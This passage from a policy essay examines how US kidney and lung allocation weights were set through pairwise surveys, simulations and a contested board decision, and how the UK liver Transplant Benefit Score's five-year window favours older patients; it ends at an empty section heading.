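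For patients who are hard to match, the committees chose an exponential curve with a base of 100,000; the lung committee had used 100. One such curve, running from 0 to 1, is (bˣ − 1)/(b − 1), where x is the share of donors the patient can't accept. With a base of 100, a patient who can't accept half of all donors scores 0.09, and one who can't accept 98% of them scores 0.91. With a base of 100,000, the same patients score 0.003 and 0.79. The steeper curve nearly eliminates the first patient's priority and, as the committees intended, leaves more room to distinguish among patients who can't accept 98% to 100% of donors.

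### From comparisons to weights

The committees still needed weights. Data can put some factors, such as blood type and immune sensitivity, on one scale without a value judgement, because both affect the chance of finding a compatible donor. But staff told the kidney committee in January 2022 that comparing that chance with medical urgency is an ethical decision (OPTN, 2022). For such decisions the network used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed for decisions with several competing criteria.

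The method infers weights from comparisons instead of asking people for them directly. A participant sees two criteria at a time and says which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a participant gives urgency a 3 over expected survival and a 5 over waiting time, and gives survival a 2 over waiting time. These answers go into a matrix in which each entry shows how many times as important the row's criterion is as the column's. The entries below the diagonal are the reciprocals of those above it.

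| | Urgency | Survival | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Waiting time | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first step in calculating the weights is to multiply the entries in each row and take the cube root of the product, because each row has three entries. This gives 2.47 for urgency (the cube root of 15), 0.87 for survival and 0.46 for waiting time. Dividing each by their total, 3.80, gives weights of about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. Saaty's procedure uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which always gives the same weights when there are three criteria.

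These answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency counts three times as much as survival, and survival twice as much as waiting time, then urgency should count six times as much as waiting time, but the participant said five. The consistency check measures how serious such mismatches are. Multiplying the urgency row by the three weights and adding the results gives 1 × 0.648 + 3 × 0.230 + 5 × 0.122, or about 1.947, which is 3.004 times urgency's own weight. Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of criteria. The excess, divided by 2 (one less than the number of criteria), is about 0.002. Dividing again by 0.58, the typical value for a randomly filled matrix of this size, gives a consistency ratio of 0.003. Saaty's rule of thumb accepts anything up to 0.1. If the participant had instead called urgency and waiting time equal, the ratio would have been 0.32, and an analyst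 would normally ask for the answers again.

A low ratio means only that a person's answers agree with one another. Someone who misunderstood every question in the same way could easily get one. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the scale matches what people mean. By convention, moving a slider one third of the way towards "extremely important" counts as about three or four times as important. On a gentler scale, where each number is the square root of Saaty's, the same three answers would produce weights of 0.49, 0.29 and 0.21. Urgency would still come first, but it would no longer outweigh the other two together.

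### What 431 people said

The kidney exercise ran on the network's website from 27 January to 23 March 2022. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people took part after staff presented it at 11 regional and ten committee meetings. Of the participants, 65% were transplant hospital professionals, 11% were other transplant, medical or research professionals, 8% worked for the organisations that recover organs from donors, and 6% worked in tissue-matching laboratories. The patient group, mostly transplant recipients and their relatives, made up 10%. The general public and others made up 1%, or about four people.

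The exercise combined the ten attributes into eight, which makes 28 pairs. Staff described each attribute as a patient, such as "an extremely (biologically) difficult to match candidate", and asked participants to assume that the two patients in a pair were otherwise identical. Larkin's results for the pairs form a consistent order. Participants preferred the medically urgent patient to all seven others, and the hard-to-match patient to the other six. Children and prior living donors came next, about level, followed by the patient with excellent expected survival, the patient who had waited 10 to 15 years, and the patient who needed a kidney after a liver transplant. The patient who lived very near the donor's hospital came last.

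This ranking differs from the existing classes, which put nearby children and prior living donors ahead of medically urgent patients for the best kidneys. It is also a ranking of extreme cases. The lowest-ranked patient lived a short drive away, and four days into the exercise, staff rewrote the description to clarify that the other patient's kidney would need a very long flight.

Participants' comments suggest that many found it hard to hold everything else equal. One objected to comparing a child with an adult who has excellent expected survival, because children can normally expect to live longer. A participant who votes for the child for that reason may be voting for survival, which the score already counts separately. Several said nearness should matter far more for kidneys in poor condition, which tolerate travel badly. A donor modifier can account for that, but a single weight can't.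 Others wanted to know whether a patient's own behaviour had made the case urgent, or worried that hospitals would game the definition of urgency.

In an earlier exercise for lungs, the staff of organ recovery organisations ranked priority for prior living donors first, while tissue-matching professionals ranked it sixth. The network's staff followed up and learned that some people had rated it lower because such patients are rare, when the question was how much priority such a patient should get if the case arose. The consistency check could have missed this misunderstanding, since each person may have applied it throughout. The network rewrote the instructions before the kidney exercise.

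Participants weighed "post-transplant survival" as a whole, so they had no say in how to divide its weight between tissue matching and longevity. They also compared a patient who had waited 10 to 15 years with others before the committee had chosen the scale for waiting time. The committee and its workgroup settled on that scale in April 2022, after the exercise had closed. It reaches 1 at ten years and keeps rising, so a 15-year wait earns 1.5 times the attribute's nominal weight.

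### Whose values the ratings hold

Larkin gives three versions of the overall ratings. The raw version pools everyone, and Larkin warns that it leans towards hospital professionals' views because so many of them took part. Pooling can also hide disagreement, as it did with the near tie between children and prior living donors, where the responses were split. Analysts usually combine people's answers with a geometric mean, so if one person gives children a 9 over prior living donors and another gives the reverse, the result is 1, the same as if both had thought the groups equally deserving.

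The second version gives each of the six groups the same influence, however many people belonged to it. Suppose hospital professionals put the weight on urgency at 0.40 and every other group put it at 0.25. The raw average would be about 0.35, and the group-adjusted average 0.275. The adjustment reduces the largest group's influence, but it also gives each of the four or so people in the public group about 65 times as much influence as each hospital professional. So few people can't represent the American public, however heavily their opinions are weighted. The result also depends on how the groups are chosen. Four of the six consist of professionals, so they hold two-thirds of the total influence even in the adjusted version.

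The kidney committee's own answers form the third version. Under the plan staff presented in January 2022, the committee would repeat the exercise after discussing everyone else's results. Its ratings therefore come from a small group that has read the comments, knows the law and has to defend the policy afterwards. The network chose the group's members largely for their expertise.

Each version thus takes its values from a different source, and none of those sources is the public. Larkin says the exercise is not an opinion survey. Staff had told the committee that the results were purely advisory, and Larkin and White say the committees used the weights as a baseline for simulation. In Bovens's terms, the participants were consulted, and the committee remained answerable for the policy.

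It is harder than it should be to tell how much the groups disagreed. In April 2022 Larkin stressed the variability in weights between groups, but by August Larkin and White described the same exercise as showing "general consistency". Both can be true, since groups may rank the factors in the same order and still differ on the size of the gaps between them. But a committee deciding whether it can safely use one set of weights for everyone needs to know how large those differences are, and a patient who read only the August summary would have had little reason to ask about them.

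The committees then made further changes. They asked for simulations of current policy and four new policies, the first of which they designed to match the community's and committees' ratings as closely as possible. That policy gave expected survival and nearness about 10% of the total weight each, although participants had preferred the patient with excellent survival to the nearby patient. The committees may have had good practical reasons for this, since people often complained in public comments about the work of shipping kidneys, but the decision was theirs and could not have come from the survey alone.

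### Choosing among simulated results

The other three policies were deliberately extreme. One raised the weight on survival from 10% to 40%, another raised nearness from 10% to 30%, and the last gave nearness extra weight for kidneys that are hard to place. Because the weights must total 100%, raising survival to 40% cuts every other weight by a third. Weaver, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *KIPA2022_01 Allocation Simulation Analysis Report*, simulated the four policies for the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which supplies the network with statistics. The simulation replays past donors and patients under new rules and assumes that surgeons accept or refuse offers as they did before.

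The simulations showed the committees effects that they could not have found by asking people to compare two imaginary patients. More weight on nearness shortened travel distances but reduced transplants for patients who are hard to match. Less weight on waiting time reduced transplant rates for Black patients and for people who had spent more than five years on dialysis. All four simulated policies gave fewer transplants than current policy to the patients who were hardest to match, even though participants had ranked difficulty of matching as the second most important attribute. The blood type scale could reduce access for people with type B unless its weight was very high, so the committee changed the scale.

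Simulations were slow, however. *Match-Run Analysis for Designing and Evaluating Allocation Policies*, by Wood, Lyden and colleagues, reports that the registry received a later simulation request on 28 March 2023 and answered it on 11 July, fifteen weeks later. At that speed a committee can test only a few policies and has to guess which ones are worth testing.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked with the kidney committee to remove this limit. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a new algorithm that uses the same underlying model as the old one but simulates a year of allocation in about 15 seconds instead of more than six hours. The paper presents results from 50,000 simulated policies, which would take more than 34 years to run one after another on the old software and about nine days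 on the new.

Members could now use an interactive website to choose the results they wanted, and the software searched tens of thousands of combinations of weights for the one that came closest. The committee wrote an objective for each attribute, such as equal access for patients at every level of matching difficulty, with as much access as possible for those hardest to match. It also added constraints, for instance that disparities by race, gender and geography could be no worse than under current policy.

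The software can rule out policies that are worse on every count, as this example with invented figures shows:

| Policy | Transplants a year for the hardest-to-match patients | Typical distance a kidney travels |
|---|---|---|
| P | 900 | 200 miles |
| Q | 700 | 120 miles |
| R | 680 | 150 miles |

Q is better than R on both results, so nobody who cares only about these two should choose R. The policies that no other policy beats on both results form what economists call the efficient frontier, and *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* introduced a framework of this kind to let policymakers explore it. The software cannot determine whether P or Q is better. A committee that picks P has decided that 200 more transplants for these patients are worth an extra 80 miles per kidney.

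In the chapter *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, public policy scholar Weimer (2025) argues that optimisation turned the weights from mainly statements of values into "design features" that the software adjusts to get good predicted results. In the analytic hierarchy process, a weight of 0.65 on urgency records a belief about how much urgency matters. In the optimised version, the weight is whatever number produces the results the committee asked for. It may be high because the committee cares a great deal about the attribute, or because the attribute's rating scale would otherwise have little effect, as with blood type B.

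The two methods also treat rare patients differently. Survey participants were told to ignore how common a case was and consider only what the patient should get. In a simulation, frequency affects every total. A few medically urgent patients hardly alter the national figures, so an optimiser using only those figures could give them almost any priority. The kidney committee therefore wrote a separate objective for them.

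Choosing weights by their simulated results is probably the better method, because a committee can see who would gain and who would lose before it adopts a policy. Surgeons and patients can judge "fewer transplants for people on long-term dialysis" much more easily than a change in a weight from 0.15 to 0.10. But the committee then depends on the simulation and on having thought of every result that matters. The policy is also harder to explain to a patient, who would have to follow a whole simulated year to understand why one weight is larger than another.

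The committee's objectives also carried over parts of existing policy. Several aimed to keep priority similar to current policy, or to avoid any loss of access compared with it. The objective for medically urgent patients was to keep their priority high, at about its existing level, though the survey had ranked them first. The committee found no consensus on what patients outside the top fifth for expected survival should get, so it dropped the sliding longevity scale and returned to the existing rule, which matches the best kidneys with that fifth. Earlier committees' values thus became part of the new objective with less discussion than a new proposal would have needed. Keeping existing rules can still be reasonable when people have planned around them. Some participants in the exercise said they had donated a kidney on the understanding that they would have priority if they ever needed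 one.

*Should the Current Zero HLA ABDR-Mismatch Priority in Kidney Allocation System Continue?* criticises the draft models for undervaluing time on dialysis. It points out that a full HLA-DR match earns one point and a year of waiting only 0.1, although their effects on kidney survival are almost equal. These are the draft's ratings before weighting, so the actual trade-off between the two also depends on the weights. The criticism is still important because participants in the exercise were never asked to compare tissue matching with waiting time. The article also argues that HLA-DR matching favours White candidates.

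### A proposal without final weights

The committee's objectives had not addressed the large number of donated kidneys that never reach a patient. In September 2023 the network's board told the kidney and pancreas committees to add the goal of reducing this waste. For kidneys, it also asked for less out-of-sequence allocation and faster ways to place organs that hospitals are likely to refuse. According to Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, the project had until then aimed mainly to move to a points system with as little disruption as possible. The decision shows that the board has final authority over the objective, which neither the survey's participants nor the researchers who ran the 50,000 simulations could have changed.

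The new goals were difficult to model. The registry tested nine combinations of statistical models for predicting which kidneys hospitals would use. The best combination reproduced the main patterns but slightly underestimated how many kidneys go unused, and none could reliably predict how long a kidney would spend in cold storage. The committee also considered changes to the score, including giving points to patients who are likely to accept an offer and reversing the usual points for waiting time when a kidney is hard to place. Either change might save kidneys, but the first would add a consideration that the 2022 exercise had not put to participants, and the second would reverse one of their preferences.

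In January 2025 the committee was still developing its proposal and expected to resume optimisation that spring. Pivo and colleagues published their account that September, with four optimised policies that each balance the objectives differently. As of Temple's update, the network was still allocating kidneys by class.

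## American lungs and skipped waiting lists: who may change or ignore the weights

The network's software ranks patients for each donated organ, and staff at the 56 regional organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, make the offers to hospitals. In the early 2020s these staff began to depart from this ranking, called the match run, far more often and to place organs with hospitals they chose themselves. In November 2025 the network's board cited this as its reason for changing the weights in the lung score, although its own lung committee had advised against any change.

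### Leaving the match run

Staff are supposed to offer a kidney to hospitals in match-run order. Policy allows a surgeon to decline it for a particular patient, and the offer then passes to the next patient. In out-of-sequence allocation, which falls outside policy, staff stop partway down the list and offer the kidney to a hospital they think will accept it. That hospital can give it to any of its patients. The hospitals they skip may never learn that a kidney was available.

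In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) tracked how often candidates were skipped, using the codes that staff and hospitals enter when a candidate doesn't get a kidney. They counted a kidney as out of sequence if any candidate above the recipient on the list had a code for being bypassed. By that measure, surgeons transplanted 328 out-of-sequence kidneys in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024. The 2024 figure was 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors that year.

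The rate for all organs together is a little lower. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, put it at one in five for 2024, according to lung committee minutes from OPTN (2025). For lungs alone, HRSA's figure was about 15%.

Staff also left the list much earlier, at a median position of 466 in 2020 and 29 in 2024. The change looks smaller when counted in hospitals instead of patients, because one hospital can have many patients on a match run. Staff had typically made offers to 12 to 14 hospitals before leaving the list in 2020, and to nine or ten in 2024. New allocation rules in 2021 had probably put patients from more hospitals near the top of each list.

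### Two kidneys from one donor

Defenders of the practice usually argue that it saves organs from going to waste. A donated organ deteriorates while staff wait for answers. One member of the lung committee calculated that going through 20 patients could take at least 11 hours, because each hospital has an hour to reply to the first notification and then 30 minutes for each patient. Another member thought that avoiding waste would always require some organs to go out of sequence. Federal regulators also judge procurement organisations partly by how many of their recovered organs reach a patient, so staff have a reason to place an organ with the first hospital they can rely on to accept it.

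Yu and colleagues tested this defence by comparing kidneys from the same donor, which are usually similar in age and quality. In 4,313 cases between 2020 and 2024, staff placed one kidney by the match run and the other out of sequence. Half of the kidneys placed by the match run went to patients in its top nine places. Those kidneys should have been hard to place if the donors' kidneys were so poor that nobody wanted them.

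In 2020, when there were only 97 of these second kidneys, staff left the waiting list at a median position of 393. By 2024 the median had fallen to 28, and in three quarters of the paired cases staff had left the list by position 77. Researchers commonly call a kidney hard to place once it has passed position 100. The hospital that had just accepted the first kidney received only about one in seven of the second ones.

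The recipients of the two kidneys differed:

| | Kidney placed in sequence | Partner placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position of the recipient | 9 | 462 |
| Median years on dialysis, among those on it | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Recipients not yet on dialysis | 10% | 17% |
| Women | 43% | 34% |
| Black recipients | 40% | 32% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23% | 29% |
| Median hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |
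| Median distance travelled, nautical miles | 122 | 164 |

Kidney policy orders patients mainly by waiting time, but the people who received the out-of-sequence kidneys had typically spent two years less on dialysis. This could have happened without anyone intending it, because staff choose a hospital, which then chooses a patient, and the network never approved the preferences behind those choices. A hospital in a hurry might pick someone who can arrive that evening with up-to-date tests, and such patients may tend to be better off. The registry data can't confirm that explanation.

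Patients who received kidneys out of sequence did not do clearly better or worse than those who received them in sequence, even though the out-of-sequence kidneys had spent nearly five hours longer in storage. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, Yu and colleagues estimated that the risk of death after an out-of-sequence transplant was 0.84 times the risk after an in-sequence one (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.02). The risk of losing the kidney was 0.87 times as high (0.70 to 1.08).

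The paired comparison has some weaknesses. The registry doesn't record whether one kidney of a pair was damaged or had unusual anatomy. Right kidneys made up 58% of the out-of-sequence group and 42% of the kidneys they were paired with. Surgeons often prefer left kidneys, which have a longer vein, so anatomy probably explains some of the decisions. A hospital might also accept one doubtful kidney from a donor but refuse the other to limit its risk.

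Yu and colleagues studied only kidneys that surgeons transplanted, so they can't say how many of them would have gone to waste if staff had kept to the list. This is a more serious limit for the argument that skipping the list prevents waste. That argument is more plausible when both of a donor's kidneys went out of sequence, since those kidneys were of somewhat lower quality in 2024. It is less plausible for the roughly 1,000 of the 11,289 out-of-sequence kidneys over the five years that had the best KDPI scores (20% or less).

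### Writing rules for exceptions

In February 2025 HRSA directed the network to deal with out-of-sequence allocation. The board's September agenda included a variance (a permitted departure from the usual policy) for expedited placement (OPTN, 2025). By November a workgroup had three teams working on definitions, compliance and a faster route for kidneys.

The first step was to define an offer. OPTN (2026) explains that until then the network had consistently tracked only the organs that surgeons transplanted, so nobody had a full record of offers. Under the draft definition, an offer counts only if staff send it through the network's electronic system, for a particular donor and candidate, with a time stamp. An auditor could then reconstruct what happened to each organ.

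The proposed expedited pathway for kidneys would set criteria for which kidneys qualify and time limits for decisions. The board also discussed letting several hospitals consider the same organ at once (OPTN, 2026, January minutes). The organ would still go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted it. This would save much of the time that staff now save by bypassing patients, without letting staff choose the hospital. Patients could also challenge the criteria in a published pathway, which they can't do with a judgement that a coordinator makes and records as a code. The proposals were only concepts at that stage, and board members still wanted room for physicians' discretion and hospitals' expertise.

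Staff changed their behaviour before any of these rules existed. Out-of-sequence allocation had fallen markedly nationwide by November 2025, and for lungs it was especially close to its earlier level, according to HRSA data in board minutes from OPTN (2025). The following April, the workgroup's chair suggested that closer oversight had caused the decline. The recorded fall may overstate the real one, because Yu and colleagues describe a practice, the ranked open offer, in which hospitals enter ordinary refusals for patients whom staff have in effect bypassed, and nobody can tell these entries from real refusals in the registry. Even so, the decline is evidence that supervision can get staff to follow the list again without a change to the weights.

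### A heavier weight on nearness

American lung allocation moved to a composite score in 2023. A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, reports that early analyses found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the score, with no drop in short-term survival after surgery. Short patients, women and some patients with sensitive immune systems seemed to have better access. The review also reports longer journeys for lungs and more out-of-sequence allocation.

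HRSA's preliminary analysis of October 2025 linked the rise in bypassing to the new score. HRSA reasoned that giving distance little weight puts patients from many hospitals near the top of the list, so staff have more calls to make and more reason to give up on following the list. The lung committee's chair, Matthew Hartwig, told the board on 7 November that the number of hospitals on each match run had grown by 50% since the change (OPTN, 2025). A larger weight on placement efficiency would move nearby patients up and reduce the number of hospitals on the list.

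The board raised that weight from 10% to 15% and cut everything else in proportion. The new weights are in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*:

| Goal | Old weight (%) | New weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology (blood type, immune sensitivity, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access (children, prior living donors) | 25 | 23.61 |
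| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

The four reduced weights fell from a total of 90 to 85, so each is now 85/90, or about 0.944, of its old value. Some opponents said the board had taken five points from the categories describing a patient's medical condition. Five is the correct total, but 1.39 of those points came from the weight for children and prior living donors, and the weight for survival on the waiting list also fell by 1.39.

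Even a cut of that size to the other weights can matter, because the weight on placement grew by half at the same time and the two effects combine. Suppose candidate C has 45 points from other factors and 2 for placement, and candidate D has 40 and 6.

| | Other factors | Placement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, old weights | 45 | 2 | 47 |
| D, old weights | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| C, new weights | 42.5 | 3 | 45.5 |
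| D, new weights | 37.8 | 9 | 46.8 |

C was ahead of D and is now behind, though neither patient's health nor location has changed. Under the old weights, one point in placement offset one point elsewhere. It now offsets about 1.59 old points (1.5 divided by 0.944). D's four-point lead in placement can therefore offset up to 6.35 points, and D is only 5 behind elsewhere.

This is only a sketch, because the board also changed the rating scale. The old score had separate ratings for travel costs and other effects of distance, while the new one uses a single scale in nautical miles. C and D would therefore get new ratings as well as new weights, so their real scores could differ from those in the table.

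### Twelve votes for no change

In mid-October the lung committee was preparing a plan to improve access for patients with blood type O, and a heavier weight on nearness could have made that harder (OPTN, 2025). The board then asked for changes that would reduce out-of-sequence allocation, and by 13 November it wanted a proposal within a week (OPTN, 2025).

On 17 November the committee considered simulations of three new distance scales. All three shortened the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles. Under the score then in force, the first 25 places on a match run included a median of 16 hospitals.

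| Option | Distance scale | Placement weight | Hospitals in first 25 places | Deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls to 50% of points between 400 and 1,000 miles | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| 2 | Falls to 25% between 400 and 1,000 miles | 15% | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| 3 | Full points up to 100 miles, then as option 2 | 10% | 15 | Beginning to rise |

The benefit was modest, because staff would deal with 14 hospitals instead of 16 and would still have to allow the same half-hour for each patient. One member said that the options treated symptoms and left the slow system of offers unchanged. The committee had spent over a year on other ways to speed up placement, which the board had approved but the network had not yet put into effect. Several members wanted to watch the falling figures for another three to six months. One asked whether being skipped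 raised a patient's risk of death at all, but nobody had the comparison needed to answer.

Members also worried about who would lose out. Short patients already had lower transplant rates, a disadvantage that falls mostly on women, and the simulations suggested that short patients and children might fare slightly worse under the policy. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients warned that the policy could backfire, because hospitals might try harder to get lungs outside the list for short patients and those with type O blood if these patients got fewer offers through it.

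HRSA's officials also had serious reasons. They said that compliance had dropped most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most, and that out-of-sequence allocation had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list. A patient who is skipped and then dies has been harmed by a decision that nobody authorised, and the agency wanted allocation to be orderly instead of arbitrary. It also pointed out that the network now faced legal liability, which was diverting money from patients to lawyers. Officials regarded the predicted change in mortality as small and partly speculative, and expected actual results about two months after a policy change.

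The regional pattern partly supports HRSA's explanation, but the recent decline counts against it, because out-of-sequence allocation was falling under the same lung score that had supposedly caused it. The score may have made bypassing the list more tempting but not unavoidable, in which case better supervision was an alternative to new weights.

Twelve of the sixteen members who attended voted to change nothing while the network monitored the trend, and the minutes record no votes for any other option. Opponents of the change call the vote unanimous, which is accurate for the recorded votes. The vice chair then asked which of the three options the committee would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose option 2, and three abstained.

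Three days later, the board's minutes recorded that committee members were unanimously uncomfortable with any change, then presented that second vote as the committee's recommendation. The board adopted the 15% weight by 30 votes to 2. The committee was sensible to name the least harmful option, because the board might otherwise have picked a worse one. But this also let the board follow the committee's advice on how to make the change, even though the committee had advised against making it.

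### Comment after the change

The board used an emergency procedure that let it act before seeking public comment. Its resolution required a comment period within six months of the change taking effect, and the change would lapse after twelve months unless the board adopted, amended or replaced it.

In February 2026 patient groups wrote to ask how the decision had been made and when the public would be heard. They complained that the policy had gone forward without clear public communication or patient engagement (Lung Transplant Foundation, 2026). The foundation later said it had received an acknowledgement but no answer. In April it resent the letter through the network's formal complaints process, with the support of 17 patient organisations. The new weights took effect in May.

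According to OPTN (2026), public comment ran from 20 May to 3 July. In June a board member noticed that no new comments had appeared since 22 May, and HRSA traced this to a fault in the web page that stopped visitors from seeing what others had written (OPTN, 2026).

Of five comments posted on 1 July, three asked the board to reverse or reconsider the change. A fourth described a family's wait for a transplant without taking a side. The fifth came from a rural transplant programme that wanted lungs to travel less. It did 11 transplants in 2018, with donor hospitals an average of 185 miles away, and 11 in a later year under the composite score, when the average was 681 miles. Distance affects more than staff convenience, since a lung that travels farther spends longer without blood.

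The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also opposed the change. Nearly 350 people had sent comments through the Lung Transplant Foundation's website, which offered a ready-made letter that took about a minute to send. Such a campaign can show that many people care about an issue, but not what a representative group of lung patients would choose.

The agenda for the board's 16 July meeting, its first regular meeting after comments closed, had no item on lungs (OPTN, 2026). By early October the board appeared not to have announced whether it would keep the change. If it does nothing, the new weights expire in May 2027.

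### Authority and legitimacy

The board had the formal authority to change the weights. It met in public, recorded its vote and has to answer to HRSA, so it satisfies much of Bovens's test of accountability. Legitimacy depends on whether the people affected have good reason to accept the decision as properly made, which is a separate question.

The emergency procedure is the weakest part of the board's case on that question. The practice the board meant to stop was already declining, and the new weights took more than five months to come into force. The later comment period lasted about six weeks and would easily have fitted into that time. A shorter one was also possible, since on 7 November the board had opened a proposal on rabies screening of donors to 30 days of expedited comment. The board could reply that staff might return to old habits once the scrutiny eased, a possibility its members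 discussed, and that software takes time to change regardless of when the public is consulted. Neither point explains why it couldn't have asked for comments in December.

The board could properly overrule the committee, because lung specialists have their own programmes to protect and a board that always had to follow its committees would have no real authority over the objective. But it owed the committee an answer. Its minutes mention enhanced monitoring and possible later adjustments, and one of its representatives had told the committee that it could propose extra points for short patients separately. The patients most exposed to the change therefore had to wait for a correction that nobody had yet written.

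Procurement staff had no authority to change the ranking and no duty to explain a bypass to the skipped patient. Sometimes they may have protected the network's priorities, for example when a hospital turned an organ down at the last minute and there was no time to start again. In the paired cases, they more often seem to have replaced those priorities with convenience or habit, to the disadvantage of patients with long waits. The code "expedited placement" does not by itself show which of these happened.

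By skipping candidates, staff also influenced the objective itself, because HRSA and the board treated widespread non-compliance as evidence that the lung score needed to change. Changing a rule can be right when people cannot realistically follow it, but the board changed the score of every lung candidate in the country before anyone had established that distance was the reason staff skipped them. The kidneys placed out of sequence in Yu and colleagues' study travelled farther than their partners, though lungs tolerate storage less well and staff may handle them differently.

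## British livers: a value choice made inside a survival model

Since 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, has used a Transplant Benefit Score to rank most adults for livers from brain-dead donors. The score is a statistical forecast, and no committee ever debated a set of weights for it. British patients who need a liver have therefore had less to argue about than opponents of the American lung policy, which had published weights.

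Previously, the transplant centre in the donor's zone received the first offer and usually gave the liver to its sickest suitable patient. Now each liver is offered first to the patient, anywhere in the country, who is expected to gain the most survival from it. On paper, Britain moved from the greatest-need rule to the greatest-gain rule.

### Two forecasts and a subtraction

One model predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list without a transplant. A second predicts how long the same patient would survive with the liver on offer. Each produces a survival curve, which gives the chance that the patient is still alive at each later date. The area under the curve up to five years is the number of years the patient can expect to live within that period. The score is the area between the two curves:

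score = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

Here S₁(t) is the chance of being alive after t years with the transplant, and S₀(t) is the chance without it. The scores are in days, so a score of 700 means about 700 extra days of life over the next five years.

At the launch, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, the models used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, including age, blood tests and the patient's type of liver disease. They now use only 16 and six, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The software calculates a new score for every patient each time a liver becomes available, so the order of two patients can change from one donor to the next.

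Urgency and expected survival are both measured in years, so the subtraction combines them without anyone having to set their relative weight. Someone did have to choose how many years ahead to count survival.

### Where the counting stops

Suppose two invented patients each have a risk of death that stays constant from year to year. The younger would live another 6.7 years on average without a transplant and 31.7 with one. The older would live 1.2 years without one and 9.2 with one. Someone who would live m years on average can expect to live m × (1 − e^(−T/m)) of the next T years. Over five years, the younger patient can expect 3.5 years without the transplant and 4.6 with it, a gain of 1.1. The older can expect 1.2 years without it and 3.9 with it, a gain of 2.7.

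| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain | Liver goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | Older |
| 10 | 3.4 | 4.9 | Older |
| 15 | 6.0 | 6.2 | Older |
| 20 | 8.5 | 7.0 | Younger |
| Whole lifetime | 25 | 8 | Younger |

The younger patient would gain three times as much over a lifetime but ranks second until the window reaches almost 16 years. In this example, doubling the window from five to ten years would not change the ranking.

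There is a reasonable case for a short window. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, but many younger patients could have one later. If lifetime gain decided who got the liver, it would go to the patient who could probably wait six years, and the other would probably die in about one. But this argument puts urgency first, whereas the scheme's stated aim is benefit. Waiting also harms patients in ways that a survival curve leaves out, such as lost years of work and family life.

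### Equally ill, differently ranked

The main evidence on age comes from *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, a 2024 study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. It used records of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough for the waiting list. The researchers added synthetic data, calculated each patient's score and compared two age groups.

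| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days of life without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days of life with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The groups were equally ill by UKELD, the British measure of severity, and by two foreign measures, but the older group's benefit score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference came from the forecasts of survival without a transplant, which differed by 598 days between the groups, compared with 26 days for the forecasts with a transplant.

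The five-year window explains why the second forecast has so little effect on the score, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so patients in most groups can expect to live roughly four and a half of those years. The window excludes the later decades, when younger patients would outlive older ones. The score therefore mostly measures need, although its designers had presented the inclusion of benefit as the improvement on the old system.

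The Edinburgh study modelled scores at one unit and did not follow actual offers. The researchers also questioned whether the older patients really had less than a third as long to live as equally ill younger ones, and warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions less accurate. One difficulty is that patients who get a transplant leave the list, so nobody sees how long they would have lived without it. A longer window would not correct errors in the predictions.

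In November 2023 the *Financial Times* published an investigation of the score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures support a weaker claim. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease, before a liver offer became likely. For some older patients, an offer could become likely at a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list.

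Younger patients also waited 156 days longer on average than people over 60, according to a BBC report cited in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*. But they already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, so the score cannot be the whole cause of the gap.

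Counting more years wouldn't necessarily put the youngest adults first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* measured survival gains over a much longer period and found 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for older patients. Its method also stops counting at a fixed point, so the youngest group's lifetime gain may be larger than 4.9 years.

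### How five years became the rule

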